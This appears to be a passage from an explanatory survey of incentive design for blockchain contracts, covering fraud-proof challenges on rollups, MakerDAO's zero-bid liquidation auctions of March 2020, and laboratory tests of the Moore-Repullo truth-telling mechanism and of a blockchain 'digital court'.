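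Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether any reward rule can protect honest challengers from losses and still make a cheat lose a set share of the deposit. If only one challenger wins, the answer depends on who controls the order:

- If the cheat sells priority, an accomplice can outbid everyone, because the payment stays within the group.
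- If a block producer sells it, competition pushes the price up to almost the whole reward, and the winner can't recover the cost of finding the fraud.
- If the order is random, each of $N$ challengers wins with probability $1/N$, so the reward has to grow with $N$.

The case in which the cheat controls the order is deliberately extreme, since a challenge period covers tens of thousands of blocks.

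Paying every valid challenger an equal share removes the reason to race. Suppose 100 people challenge, 40 of them work for the cheat, each challenge costs 50, and the designer wants the cheat's side to lose at least 80% of the deposit. The contract can then pay out at most half the deposit, because the cheat's side gets back 40% of whatever is paid. Honest challengers need 50 each to cover their costs, and since shares are equal, all 100 challengers must receive that much. The payout is therefore at least 5,000 and the deposit at least 10,000. The same deposit is enough for 200 challengers if the cheat still controls only 40. Above 200, the deposit has to grow with the number of challengers.

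The weak point is the assumption that the cheat controls fewer than half of the challengers. Splitting the reward equally among accounts encourages people to open more of them, as in Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's example of a reward of 10. Requiring each account to lock a deposit and make a valid challenge limits this but doesn't prevent it.

### Attackers who only want to cause a delay

Someone can also post a false claim to delay withdrawals, even if they expect it to be rejected. On Arbitrum, a dispute that starts at the last moment can hold up withdrawals for up to 14 days in total. Arbitrum set the deposit for posting a claim by estimating what this delay would cost its users. In October 2024 the rollup held about \$3.4 billion, and delaying all of it by one extra week would cost about \$3.27 million at 5% annual interest. The recommended deposit is 3,600 ETH, worth about \$9.2 million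 at the time. Honest users who can't afford that much can pool their money in a contract that posts the claim for them.

Attackers may instead try to outspend the defenders. *Fraud proofs war* (Donno, 2024) calls this an exhaustion attack. Each false move forces an honest party to respond, pay fees and lock up more money. Arbitrum's deposits are meant to make an attacker spend \$6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would be safer, but it would require a deposit of a million ETH. Arbitrum chose its figures for Arbitrum One, and it advises other networks built on its software to let only approved parties make and challenge claims.

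OP Mainnet has much smaller initial stakes, but a disputed claim there doesn't block later claims. Users can withdraw using one of those once the contract has confirmed it.

Some newer systems replace the long dispute with a single cryptographic proof. In Base's design, anyone with access to a proving service can recalculate the results and submit a proof that the claim was wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that a single proof turns the challenge into a race that favours the cheat, who already knows about the fraud and can prepare the proof in advance.

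### Paying for checks that find nothing

Contracts can escape the verifier's dilemma by rewarding work on true claims as well. In Mamageishvili and Felten's attention test, each checker has to post a short message about a claim with probability $P$. A hash of the checker's private key, a random number and the calculated result determines who has to post, so nobody can tell whether it's their turn without knowing the result. A checker who posts correctly receives $t$ and pays a fee of $k$, and one who misses a turn loses $L$. Checking is worthwhile if

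$$-c + P(t-k) > -PL, \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{c}{t-k+L}.$$

Suppose a check costs \$1, a message costs \$0.50, the payment is \$200.50 and the fine is \$1,000. Testing each checker once in 1,200 claims is then enough to keep them honest. But checkers will only take the job if it covers their costs, including 5% annual interest on the stake, and that requires testing each of them about once in 200 claims. With a claim every hour, this costs the rollup about \$8,800 a year per checker.

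Lee's *Looking for Attention* proposes a simpler test that relies only on fines. The contract occasionally picks one validator, who must supply the two hashes that combine to give the claimed result. Lee finds that fines below \$1,000 and tests on fewer than 1% of claims can be enough. For example, if the contract tests one of ten validators on 1% of claims and the fine is \$1,000, a lazy validator loses \$1 per claim on average.

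In both designs, a lazy checker might get the answer from someone else. The worst source would be the claimant, who could hand out the false result along with whatever the checkers need to pass the test.

The designer can also plant false claims. If a check costs \$1 and the reward is \$10,000, planting slightly more than one false claim in 10,000 makes checking profitable even if Ben is always honest. With hourly claims, that is about one planted claim every 14 months, at an average cost of \$1 per claim. Mamageishvili and Felten note that an ordinary claimant would never do this because it loses money, so the designer has to. Every planted claim also delays withdrawals.

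Arbitrum says later versions could include attention tests. For the launch of its open system, it instead recommended paying people who lock up deposits and post claims a fee close to what Ethereum's validators earn, roughly 3% to 4% a year. The fee compensates depositors for tying up their capital but doesn't reward anyone for checking other people's claims.

### MakerDAO's auctions in March 2020

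Lending contracts depend on volunteers too. MakerDAO issues Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar, to borrowers who lock up collateral such as ether. If the collateral falls too far in value, the contract auctions it to repay the debt. The bidders, called keepers, are mostly automated programs.

Until MakerDAO redesigned the auction, keepers first offered rising amounts of Dai for all the collateral. Once a bid covered the debt and a penalty, they competed by accepting less collateral for the same amount of Dai, and the borrower got the rest back. *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) records a small auction from June 2020 in which this worked well. Four keepers offered 26.205 Dai for 0.126, 0.122, 0.118 and finally 0.115 ETH within about two minutes. The winner paid only 0.64% less than the market price.

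On March 12, 2020, the price of ether fell by more than 40%, which triggered almost 4,000 auctions for about \$10.4 million of collateral. Several problems kept keepers out of the auctions. Transaction fees jumped as people rushed to trade, and many bids never reached a block. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) reports that some bots malfunctioned during the crash. Keepers also had to bid in Dai, which borrowers were buying to repay their own loans. A later revision of *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019) reports that buyers paid about \$1.10 per Dai.

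A keeper who expects no rivals does best to bid zero, and some did. Suppose Ana borrowed 1,000 Dai against 10 ETH, the price of ETH fell to \$140, and she owed 1,100 Dai with the penalty. In a competitive auction, a keeper would have paid the 1,100 Dai for about 7.9 ETH, and Ana would have got 2.1 ETH back. If a bid of zero won, the keeper got all 10 ETH, worth \$1,400, for free, Ana got nothing back, and 1,000 Dai remained in circulation without collateral.

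*Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) reports that about \$8 million of collateral sold for almost nothing. *While Stability Lasts* (2020) explains that MakerDAO had to sell new tokens to cover the shortfall in its accounts. Holders of its existing tokens therefore bore part of the loss.

The auction code did what its programmers intended, so this was an incentive failure, although faulty bots made it worse. The rules depended on at least two working bidders. If ten keepers each get a bid through with probability 0.9, an auction practically never has just one bidder. If that probability falls to 0.05, about 79% of auctions with any bids have only one. These figures assume that keepers fail independently, which they don't when the same congestion affects them all. Competition was thin to begin with. *An Empirical Study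 of DeFi Liquidations* counts an average of only 2.63 bids per auction across 6,762 MakerDAO liquidations.

MakerDAO first changed the auction's settings and later replaced the format. *StableSims* (2022) describes the new format, Liquidations 2.0. An oracle sets the starting price, which then falls until a keeper buys. If the price falls too far or the auction runs too long, someone has to restart the auction, so a lone keeper can't wait for the price to reach zero. Keepers no longer have to lock up Dai during the auction and can pay with a flash loan, so people with a working bot but little capital can take part. The new format still needs a correct oracle price and at least one keeper who can get a transaction into a block.

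Other lenders sell collateral at a fixed discount instead of auctioning it. On Compound, the first person to repay part of an unsafe loan gets the discount. *Liquidations* (2020) finds that liquidators acted in the first possible block in about 26% of cases in 2019 and 70% in 2020. Most of the collateral changed hands on a few days, including March 12 and July 29, 2020. A liquidator therefore earns most of its income in a few hours but has to keep a bot ready for months.

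### Too many volunteers

When the reward is large and easy to see, the problem is often that too many participants compete for it. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Prrr*, study contracts that need one report and pay whoever gets it into a block. They count more than 1,000 such reports a day on Ethereum, costing about 14 times as much as the median transaction in the same blocks. Competitors bid against each other for priority, and most of the reward ends up with block producers. This also makes the verifier's dilemma worse, because the $R$ in $c/R$ is only what the checker keeps. If a reward is \$10,000 and the winner has to pay \$9,900 for priority, the checker's incentive is \$100.

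Chen and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the contract treats all reports alike. Suppose it pays 10 for one report, and Ana pays the producer 6 to include hers, keeping 4. Carla, whose report was left out, can offer the producer 7.33 to use hers instead and keep 2.67. Ana then has to offer more, and the bidding continues until nobody keeps anything. The theorem covers any contract that accepts a limited number of reports, gets one promptly and rewards people in proportion to the reports they prepare. Once there are more reports than places, everyone who submits reports earns zero.

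The proposed remedy, Personal Random Rewards for Reporting, gives each report a random value. The producer is supposed to include the two reports with the highest values, in order. The producer receives the second-highest value, and whoever submitted the highest-value report receives the difference between the two. Suppose the lowest possible value is 2, and Ana's, Ben's and Carla's reports draw 10, 8 and 2. If the producer includes Ana's and Ben's reports as intended, the producer receives 8 and Ana receives 2.

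| Reports in the block, in order | Producer gets | Owner of first report gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, Ben | 8 | 2 |
| Ana | 2 | 8 |
| Ben, Ana | 0 | 6 |
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 0 | 8 |

Ben can't profit by paying the producer to omit Ana's report. A block with only his report would pay him 6 and the producer 2, for a total of 8, and the producer already gets 8 by following the rules. Ana can't profit by paying the producer to omit Ben's report either, because she and the producer together get 10 whether or not it is included. Following the protocol is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

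People who submit reports must not know the reports' values beforehand. If Ana knew she owned the top two reports, she would withhold the one worth 8 and raise her reward from 2 to 8. The producer therefore draws the values with a private key, and anyone can verify the draw afterwards. Each report must also require computing work or a stake, or people would submit thousands of them to get extra draws.

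The design is expensive. People who dislike their draw could pay the producer to skip the block and try again, so the producer's minimum reward must exceed their combined expected earnings. More than half of the money therefore goes to producers. In one version, the second-highest value rises with the number of reports, while the average gap between the top two values stays the same. With a minimum of 6, an average gap of 5 and ten competing reports, the owners earn an average of 0.50 per report and the producer earns about 15.60. With a hundred reports, the owners earn 0.05 per report and the producer about 26.90. Another version caps the total but requires the designer to know the maximum number of reports.

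Chen and colleagues require only that people earn something before subtracting the cost of preparing a report. If each report costs 1 to prepare and the owners share 5, at most five reports can cover their costs. The method also pays only when there is something to report, so it suits regular duties, such as posting a rollup's hourly claim, better than watching for fraud, where someone may check for years without earning anything.

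## How people and programs behave in these mechanisms

Schwartzbach's escrow needs an arbiter because the code can't verify whether the camera arrived. Ana and Ben both know whether it did, and economists have long looked for rules that make two people reveal to an outsider what they both know. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) argues that smart contracts could make such rules practical.

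Holden and Malani study hold-up, where one party demands better terms after the other has spent money that pays off only if the deal goes ahead. In a well-known American case, a cannery shipped fishermen from San Francisco to Alaska for \$50 each plus two cents per salmon, and on arrival they refused to fish for less than \$100 plus two cents. One court upheld the new wage, but a higher court threw it out. Fear of hold-up also discourages investment. In Holden and Malani's example, a phone maker can spend 5 to make a glass part worth 8 more to it, and its supplier can spend 5 to make the part 6 cheaper to produce. If the two will later renegotiate and split every gain equally, the phone maker would get back only 4 and the supplier only 3, so neither invests and together they earn 16 instead of 20.

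They could avoid this by tying the price to the part's true value and cost, but a court can't observe either. A mechanism could fine them for lying, but courts often refuse to enforce penalties larger than the actual damage, and the parties may renegotiate a penalty once it falls due. A smart contract already holds the money and takes the fine automatically. (Both economists were consultants to a blockchain start-up when they wrote the paper, which they say has no bearing on the argument.)

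### The Moore-Repullo mechanism

The simplest version asks both parties for the value and fines them if their answers differ. It is then an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, but also for both to tell the same lie. In 1988 John Moore and Rafael Repullo removed the equilibria in which both lie by having the parties move in turn. Suppose Ben makes an item that turns out to be worth either 70 or 20 to Ana. Both know which, and they want her to pay half its value.

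1. **Report.** Ana reports "high" or "low".
2. **Challenge.** Ben accepts the report or challenges it. If he accepts, Ana pays 35 for "high" or 10 for "low", and the game ends.
3. **Fine.** If he challenges, Ana pays a fine of 25.
4. **Test offer.** The contract offers her the item for 75 if she reported "high" and for 25 if she reported "low". If she buys, Ben gets the price and her fine. If she refuses, he pays a fine of 25 too, and someone destroys the item.

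The test offer at 25 separates liars from honest buyers because buying at that price is profitable if the item is worth 70 but not if it is worth 20. The table shows the gains when the item is worth 70.

| Ana reports | Ben | Ana's response to the test offer | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | accepts | none | 35 | 35 |
| High | challenges | refuses | −25 | −25 |
| High | challenges | buys | −30 | 100 |
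| Low | accepts | none | 60 | 10 |
| Low | challenges | buys | 20 | 50 |
| Low | challenges | refuses | −25 | −25 |

If Ana lies and Ben challenges her, her best choice is to buy. Ben would then get 50 instead of 10, so he challenges. Ana foresees this and tells the truth, which earns her 35 instead of 20. If the item is worth only 20, she would refuse the test offer, so Ben does not challenge her honest report of "low". Truth-telling is the only subgame perfect equilibrium outcome.

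A smart contract can take the fines, but it can't destroy a physical item. Suppose Ana refuses the test offer and then buys the item from Ben privately for 35. She ends up with 10, which is only 10 less than if she had accepted. Under the original rules, refusing would cost her 45.

### Truth-telling in the laboratory

Holden also helped to test the mechanism. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. An earlier draft, *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information* (2014), describes the main experiment, in which 348 students at the University of Melbourne played the game above for money. Each student played ten rounds knowing the value exactly and ten with a slightly unreliable signal of it, and never met the same partner twice under the same conditions.

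When both sides knew the value, the last two stages worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and only 4.8% of truthful "high" reports, and buyers who had lied accepted the test offer more than 90% of the time. But buyers still lied on 30.8% of the high-value items. They lied less with practice, but the rate was still above 20% in the tenth round.

The buyers feared that sellers would challenge honest reports. In a follow-up with 90 people, Aghion and colleagues paid buyers for accurate estimates of the sellers' behaviour.

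| | Buyers' average estimate | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller challenges a truthful "high" | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Seller challenges a lie | 58.7% | 85.0% |

At the actual rates, telling the truth about a high-value item earned a buyer about 29.50 on average and lying earned 26. At the rates buyers expected, telling the truth would have earned about 17 and lying about 36.50. Buyers who always lied couldn't discover their mistake, because they never saw what happened after an honest report. In this follow-up, 29% of buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds.

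Taking away the seller's right to challenge a "high" report removes the reason for this fear. In sessions with that rule, the rate of lying fell to 7.1% among buyers who played the noise-free version second. The simpler rule is enough when only the buyer's value is in question, but it can't replace the full mechanism when both sides have something to reveal.

### Small doubts about the value

In the other rounds, buyer and seller each drew a separate signal that was correct 95% or 90% of the time. Holden, Aghion, Fudenberg, Kunimoto and Tercieux had already proved in 2012 that even tiny doubts of this kind can make the mechanism fail.

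Suppose everyone reports honestly and each signal is 95% reliable. Ana gets a signal that the item is worth 20 and reports "low", and Ben challenges. An honest Ben would challenge only if his own signal were 70, so Ana concludes that one of the two signals is wrong. They are equally reliable, so her expected value for the item is now 45, and she buys it for 25. But if she will buy, Ben gains by challenging even when his signal was also 20, because he gets 50 instead of 10. Honest reporting by both sides therefore can't be an equilibrium. Making the signals 99.99% reliable doesn't help, because the two conflicting signals would still be equally reliable.

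The experiment showed the same pattern.

| | Exact value | 5% noise | 10% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer with a high signal reports "low" | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Seller with a low signal challenges "low" | 4.1% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyer with a low signal buys after such a challenge | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

In a further test with 1% noise, buyers lied about as often as with 5%. Noise mainly reduced buyers' earnings, which late in the sessions dropped from an average of 18.9 to 13.8 with 5% noise and 12.1 with 10%. Sellers' earnings hardly changed, since a buyer who lies and then accepts the test offer pays money to the seller.

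Holden and Malani concede that smart contracts can't solve this problem. They suggest that an open ledger may reduce it somewhat, but a ledger records transactions, not what a part is worth to its buyer.

### Fines that provoke retaliation

The Melbourne experiment was designed to make revenge expensive. A liar who refused the test offer gave up 45 to cost the seller 75. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* that larger fines provoke retaliation even against justified challenges.

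In the experiment, the seller first chooses low or high effort. Low effort costs 30 and produces an item worth 120 to the buyer, and high effort costs 120 and produces one worth 260. The buyer may report any multiple of 20 from 100 to 300. An honest report of 260 sets a price of 190, which leaves each side with 70. The test offer is always 5 above the reported value, and both fines are 250.

Suppose Ana reports 240 for an item worth 260. The price falls to 175, so she gains 15 if Ben accepts. If he challenges, she pays 250 and can then buy the item at 245. Buying would gain her 15, but refusing would leave Ben with a loss of 250 instead of a gain of 495, before counting his effort. By refusing, she can make Ben 745 worse off while giving up only 15, or about two cents for each dollar he loses.

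Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, report that sellers chose high effort in 57% of 460 trades. After high effort, buyers told small lies 54% of the time. Sellers challenged only 26% of these lies, and buyers refused 94% of the resulting test offers. Most sellers correctly expected a refusal, so they had good reason not to challenge. When the students playing these roles could choose whether to keep the mechanism for later rounds, buyers opted out 58% of the time.

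Reducing the fine to 80 (and all prices by 20) made sellers more willing to challenge but caused a different problem. After high effort, 41% of buyers reported the lowest possible value, 100. They expected a challenge, and 65 of the 68 buyers challenged after a very low report accepted the test offer. A buyer who did this was sure to earn 75, whereas one who reported honestly earned 90 if the seller accepted the report and lost 80 if the seller didn't.

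The table compares the price of revenge in three experiments. For the last two, it uses a report of 240 for an item worth 260, and the refusals cover all small lies after high effort.

| Experiment | Buyer gives up | Seller loses | Cost of taking 1 from the seller | Test offers refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melbourne, fines of 25 | 45 | 75 | 0.60 | under 10% |
| Fines of 80 | 15 | 405 | 0.04 | 56% |
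| Fines of 250 | 15 | 745 | 0.02 | 94% |

The experiments differ in other ways too, and the 56% comes from only 16 cases. Still, the figures suggest that people take revenge when it is cheap. In textbook theory, a larger fine is a stronger incentive, but here it also lets an angry buyer destroy more of the seller's money.

### Mistakes, spite, honesty and outside profit

The students might have misunderstood the game, so Fehr and colleagues trained 80 others more thoroughly. The instructions explained the partner's financial incentives as well as the student's own, and each student played six rounds against a program that always chose the move that maximized its own payoff. Confusion explained much of the trouble. Small lies after high effort fell from 54% to 19%, and sellers challenged 72% of those lies.

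Training didn't remove the spite. After high effort, buyers who had understated the value by just 20 still refused 15 of 20 test offers. Buyers choosing at random would have refused about half, and buyers who made errors but leaned towards the better option would have refused fewer. The average pair earned 54.5, but could have earned 90 without any mechanism and 140 if the mechanism had worked.

*Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), an earlier version of the study, also describes a questionnaire that measured how readily students retaliate when treated unkindly. They completed it two weeks before the main experiment. Buyers who scored above the median were 22 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie, perhaps because they already knew they would refuse a test offer.

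Other people are honest even when they think it will cost them money. In the Melbourne follow-up, 73% of truthful reports came from buyers whose own estimates implied that they would earn more by lying. A designer who credited the fines for these buyers' honesty would be too optimistic about a market with less scrupulous buyers.

Someone with money at stake outside the mechanism may look irrational when their choices make financial sense. UMA voters with Polymarket bets are a documented case. They come out ahead by losing 0.1% of their stake if the false answer wins them more on a bet. Training would only make such people better at finding profitable ways to deviate. The designer has to find out how much they could gain outside the mechanism and set a larger penalty, or keep them out of the decision.

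### A mechanism that fines the seller first

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening's fix uses the seller's resentment. Ana and Ben report the value at the same time. If they agree, they trade at the corresponding price. If they disagree, Ben pays a fine immediately and then decides whether to challenge.

In an example with the same prices and fines of 250, Ana reports 240 for an item worth 260 while Ben tells the truth. Under the original rules, a challenge that Ana refuses costs Ben 425, which is the price of 175 he could have accepted plus his fine of 250. Under the new rules, he loses the 250 whether or not he challenges, so challenging costs him only 175. He also has a reason to be angry, because her lie has just cost him a fine. If he expects her to refuse, he would challenge under the original rules only if he were willing to spend \$1.27 to take a dollar from her, compared with 52 cents under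 the new rules.

Fehr and colleagues tested a mechanism of this kind in 400 trades with ordinary instructions and 400 with the longer training.

| | Ordinary instructions | Longer training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trades with high effort | 278 | 366 |
| Truthful reports after high effort, each side | about 75% | at least 93% |
| Trades lost because the buyer refused the test offer | 76 | 14 |

With ordinary instructions, sellers challenged 50 of the 53 reports where the buyer's understatement of the value caused the disagreement, and buyers accepted 37 of the test offers. Most of the lost trades came from other disagreements. The mechanism is much better than the original, but it worked very well only with people who had practised against a computer.

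The new rules also bring back a problem that Moore and Repullo had removed. If Ben expects Ana to falsely report 240, he may report 240 too, to avoid a fine for disagreeing. Fehr and colleagues prove that for some combinations of spiteful buyers and sellers, this shared lie is an equilibrium under the new mechanism but not under the original. They leave open whether any mechanism can work for every degree of spite.

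### Programs that make threats binding

If participants left their moves to programs like the one used in training, spite would no longer be a problem. But a participant can also choose a program because it will not back down. In the Melbourne game, suppose Ana learns that the item is worth 70 and locks 100 in a side contract that returns the money only if she refuses any test offer. Ben now loses 25 by challenging her lie and earns 10 by accepting it, so he accepts, and Ana gets 60 instead of 35.

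Ben can do something similar if he commits first, binding himself to challenge whatever Ana reports. An honest "high" would now cost her 25, so she does best to report "low" and buy the item for 25. She ends up with 20 and Ben with 50, instead of 35 each. The Melbourne buyers feared this, and a side contract would make their fear reasonable.

The Moore-Repullo mechanism is therefore not Stackelberg resilient. Holden and Malani want to use smart contracts because they make the fines binding, but smart contracts also make threats against the mechanism binding. Forbidding challenges to "high" reports removes Ben's threat but not Ana's.

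Programs also fail through coding errors, as some liquidation bots did when ether crashed in March 2020. Better testing would have helped the owners of those bots. Other bots took collateral for nothing by bidding zero, and better testing would only have made them do so more reliably.

### From students to contracts

The students played for small sums. A fine of 25 in the Melbourne game was worth A\$2.50, and the average participant took home about A\$51. People can easily give up a dollar or two in anger, but a company would probably think harder before refusing a delivery worth millions. Firms also have experience and advisers, so they should make fewer mistakes than students playing their first ten rounds. People who distrust a mechanism can also stay out of it, as most of the buyers did when they had the choice.

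Real contracts are harder than the experiment in other ways too. The experimenters explained every payoff, checked that the students understood them, and told both sides the exact value. Even signals that were right 99% of the time led to more lying, and a supplier can rarely be that sure what a part is worth to its customer. The students also couldn't deploy side contracts, open extra accounts or bribe anyone.

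The exact rates probably don't carry over, and retaliation may well be rarer when a lot of money is at stake. The problems caused by small doubts seem more likely to carry over, because they don't depend on anyone being confused or angry. Users in an Ethereum fee auction bid much as the theory predicts, but they can see the base fee and don't have to guess whether anyone will retaliate.

### Protection against a few unpredictable participants

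A security margin, like the one in the escrow with an arbiter, protects a contract against mistakes and outside profits smaller than the margin. In the Melbourne game, Ana loses 15 by lying and Ben loses 60 by challenging an honest "high". But Ana has her margin only if she trusts Ben not to challenge honest reports. If she thinks he will challenge one in four, telling the truth earns her $35 - 60 \times 0.25 = 20$ on average, the same as a lie that he is certain to challenge. The average buyer in the follow-up put the chance of such a challenge at 30%.

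Joseph Halpern and colleagues use a condition that doesn't require this trust. An equilibrium is $t$-immune if nobody who follows it is worse off when up to $t$ other participants act arbitrarily. It is $k$-resilient if no group of up to $k$ participants can gain by deviating together. A robust design has both properties, so it can handle participants whose aims the designer can't guess as well as groups seeking a profit.

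The Moore-Repullo mechanism isn't immune to even one such person, since a seller who challenges for no reason turns an honest buyer's gain of 35 into a loss of 25. The vote on Ana's late flight can withstand up to 49 of its 99 voters switching from the truth to random votes, because the 50 who still tell the truth win and collect their 10.

In a sale between two people, this kind of protection severely limits which contracts can be used. Fehr and colleagues examine a closely related condition from work by Bierbrauer and Netzer, under which neither side's report can affect the other's payoff, so neither can use it to punish the other. If the contract must also induce honest reports and pass all the buyer's money to the seller, only fixed-price contracts remain, and at most one side may choose whether to trade. Nobody can retaliate under a fixed price, but Ben gets paid the same whether the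 item is worth 120 or 260, so he has no reason to make the better one.

### A court that needs a few honest people

Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Blockchain Enforcement*, rely on some people being honest even when lying would benefit them. Their "digital court" is a contract that punishes people for breaking an agreement made elsewhere. The participants lock up money, carry out the agreement off the blockchain, and then report to the contract who broke it. The contract fines whoever the others find guilty. This design assumes that the participants can all verify who broke the agreement, though the code can't.

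In the first design, the contract also fines jurors whose reports disagree. This makes honest reporting an equilibrium, but so is every juror telling the same lie. The second design lets a juror report any number between 0 (innocent) and 1 (guilty), and convicts by majority. It still fines jurors for disagreeing, and each juror believes some of the others might be honest on principle.

For example, suppose Ben is guilty, and Ana and Carla are the jurors. The fine grows with the square of the difference between their reports. Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that Carla will honestly report 1. Otherwise, Carla is out for money and will report some number $x$. Ana's best report is the average of what she expects,

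$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95x,$$

which is always a little closer to the truth than $x$. If she expects a selfish Carla to report 0, she reports 0.05. But a selfish Carla can work this out and report 0.0975, to which Ana's best answer is about 0.14. The only number at which this reasoning stops is 1, so even selfish jurors convict him.

The court can still work when some people like to lie. If Ana thinks that Carla is honest with probability 5% and malicious with probability 2%, the reasoning stops at $0.05/(0.05+0.02)$, or about 0.71, which is still above one half. This matches Matsushima and Noda's condition that honest people must be more likely than malicious ones. Honest people can otherwise be arbitrarily rare, and the court doesn't have to identify them.

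The weak point is how much reasoning the jurors have to do. Starting from 0 with a 5% chance of honesty, they need 14 steps just to get past one half. Aghion and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people carried out only a few steps of similar chains of reasoning. In one of them, incentive-compatible versions with 8 and 12 stages did worse than a 4-stage version that wasn't incentive compatible. The basic analysis also doesn't allow for jurors who care whether the accused has to pay, such as anyone with a grudge against Ben. And if the sale involved only Ana and Ben, the court would have only one juror for each defendant, and no second report to compare.

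By chance, a case can also get several malicious jurors, who may convict an innocent person. To address this, Matsushima and Noda's later designs set the fines for disagreement high enough that even malicious jurors prefer to tell the truth. The final version keeps the fine on honest jurors very small when everyone follows the equilibrium.

The contract contains only deposits and verdicts, so it reveals nothing about the agreement it enforces. This protects the participants' privacy and keeps transaction fees low, but it can also help criminals. Members of a bidding ring could promise to stay out of each other's auctions and have the digital court fine anyone who broke the promise. A regulator reading the contract couldn't tell whether it enforced that promise or a delivery date.
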